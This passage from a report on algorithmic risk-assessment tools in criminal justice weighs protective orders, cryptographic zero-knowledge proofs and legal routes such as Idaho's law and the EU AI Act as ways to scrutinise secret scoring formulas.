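The main objection is that a simple tool may predict less well. Dribia trained a model that combines many decision trees, and its AUC was 3 to 30 percent higher than that of RisCanvi's current formulas, depending on the type of risk. This is some evidence that complexity helps, but the existing formulas are older, and each leaves out some of the factors that were important in the new model. A fairer test would compare the new model with the best simple formula fitted to the same data. Publishing a tool also doesn't guarantee that its software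 is correct, as OxRec showed.

#### Disclosure to experts under a protective order

A court can let a defence expert inspect the formula under a protective order, which forbids the expert to reveal it. This addresses the vendor's concern about competitors while giving the defence access to the whole calculation. Casper and colleagues point to precedents in other fields, such as financial auditors bound by confidentiality clauses and nuclear inspectors who work on site. They add that competitors regularly try to recruit a developer's employees, who may therefore pose a greater risk than auditors.

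*United States v. Johnson*, a federal case in New York, shows the value of this remedy and the main objection to it. In 2016 the judge ordered the city's crime laboratory to give a defence expert the code of its DNA analysis program. The expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations in a way users might not notice. The protective order kept the details from other defendants until the judge lifted it in 2017. Under such orders, each defendant may have to hire an expert to find the same fault again.

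#### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret formula without showing it to anyone. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them:

> commitment = H(w, r)

Here *H* is a hash function, *w* the weights and *r* a long random number. Without *r*, an outsider could try plausible weights until one set produced the published commitment. If the vendor later changes the weights, the new weights will not match the commitment.

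For each person scored, the vendor then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. For a person with answers *x* and score *s*, the statement is:

> the vendor knows w and r such that H(w, r) = commitment and f_w(x) = s

This would solve the problem of versions, because every defendant could check that the committed formula produced their score. The vendor could also prove general properties of the formula. For example, if the formula is a weighted sum with a race field, the vendor could prove that the weight on race is zero without revealing the other weights.

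However, a proof covers only the property somebody thought to state. The faulty OxRec software could have passed a test that every score came from the committed version, because that version would have contained the wrong weight. A proof that race has no weight doesn't rule out proxies for race, and no proof about the formula can detect a wrong answer on the questionnaire. Exact scores also leak information. If the score is a weighted sum, each person's answers and score give an equation for the weights, so enough cases would reveal the formula the proofs were meant to protect.

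### Legal routes to access

In the United States, access depends largely on the state and the court. ProPublica got the COMPAS scores from Broward County through a public records request, but such requests don't necessarily cover a vendor's formula. The court in *Loomis* didn't order Northpointe to disclose its formula either. A 2019 Idaho law gives more access to pretrial risk assessment tools. It opens the data and documents behind them to public inspection, lets defendants review how their own score was calculated, and stops vendors from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in criminal cases. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it wouldn't have helped a defendant like Loomis, who was challenging a sentence.

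The European Union's AI Act lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. The Act counts bodies that carry out sentences as law enforcement authorities, which can include prisons and probation services. Makers of high-risk systems must document them, keep logs and meet standards for data quality and human oversight. A fixed weighted sum such as OxRec may not count as an AI system, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

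These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament sets these dates for tools used by public authorities:

| Tool | When the high-risk duties apply |
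|---|---|
| First used on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in use, but with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| Already in use, with no such change | By 2 August 2030 |

The postponement also means that more tools count as already in use. An agency that introduces a tool in November 2027 and does not change its design has until August 2030 to comply.

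Once the duties apply, the access goes mainly to public authorities. Article 74 of the Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and training data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and checks have proved insufficient.

Under the EU AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can request information and documentation through the market surveillance authority. Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the agency to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't entitle them to the formula. The Act gives journalists and independent researchers no general right to query a tool or read its code.
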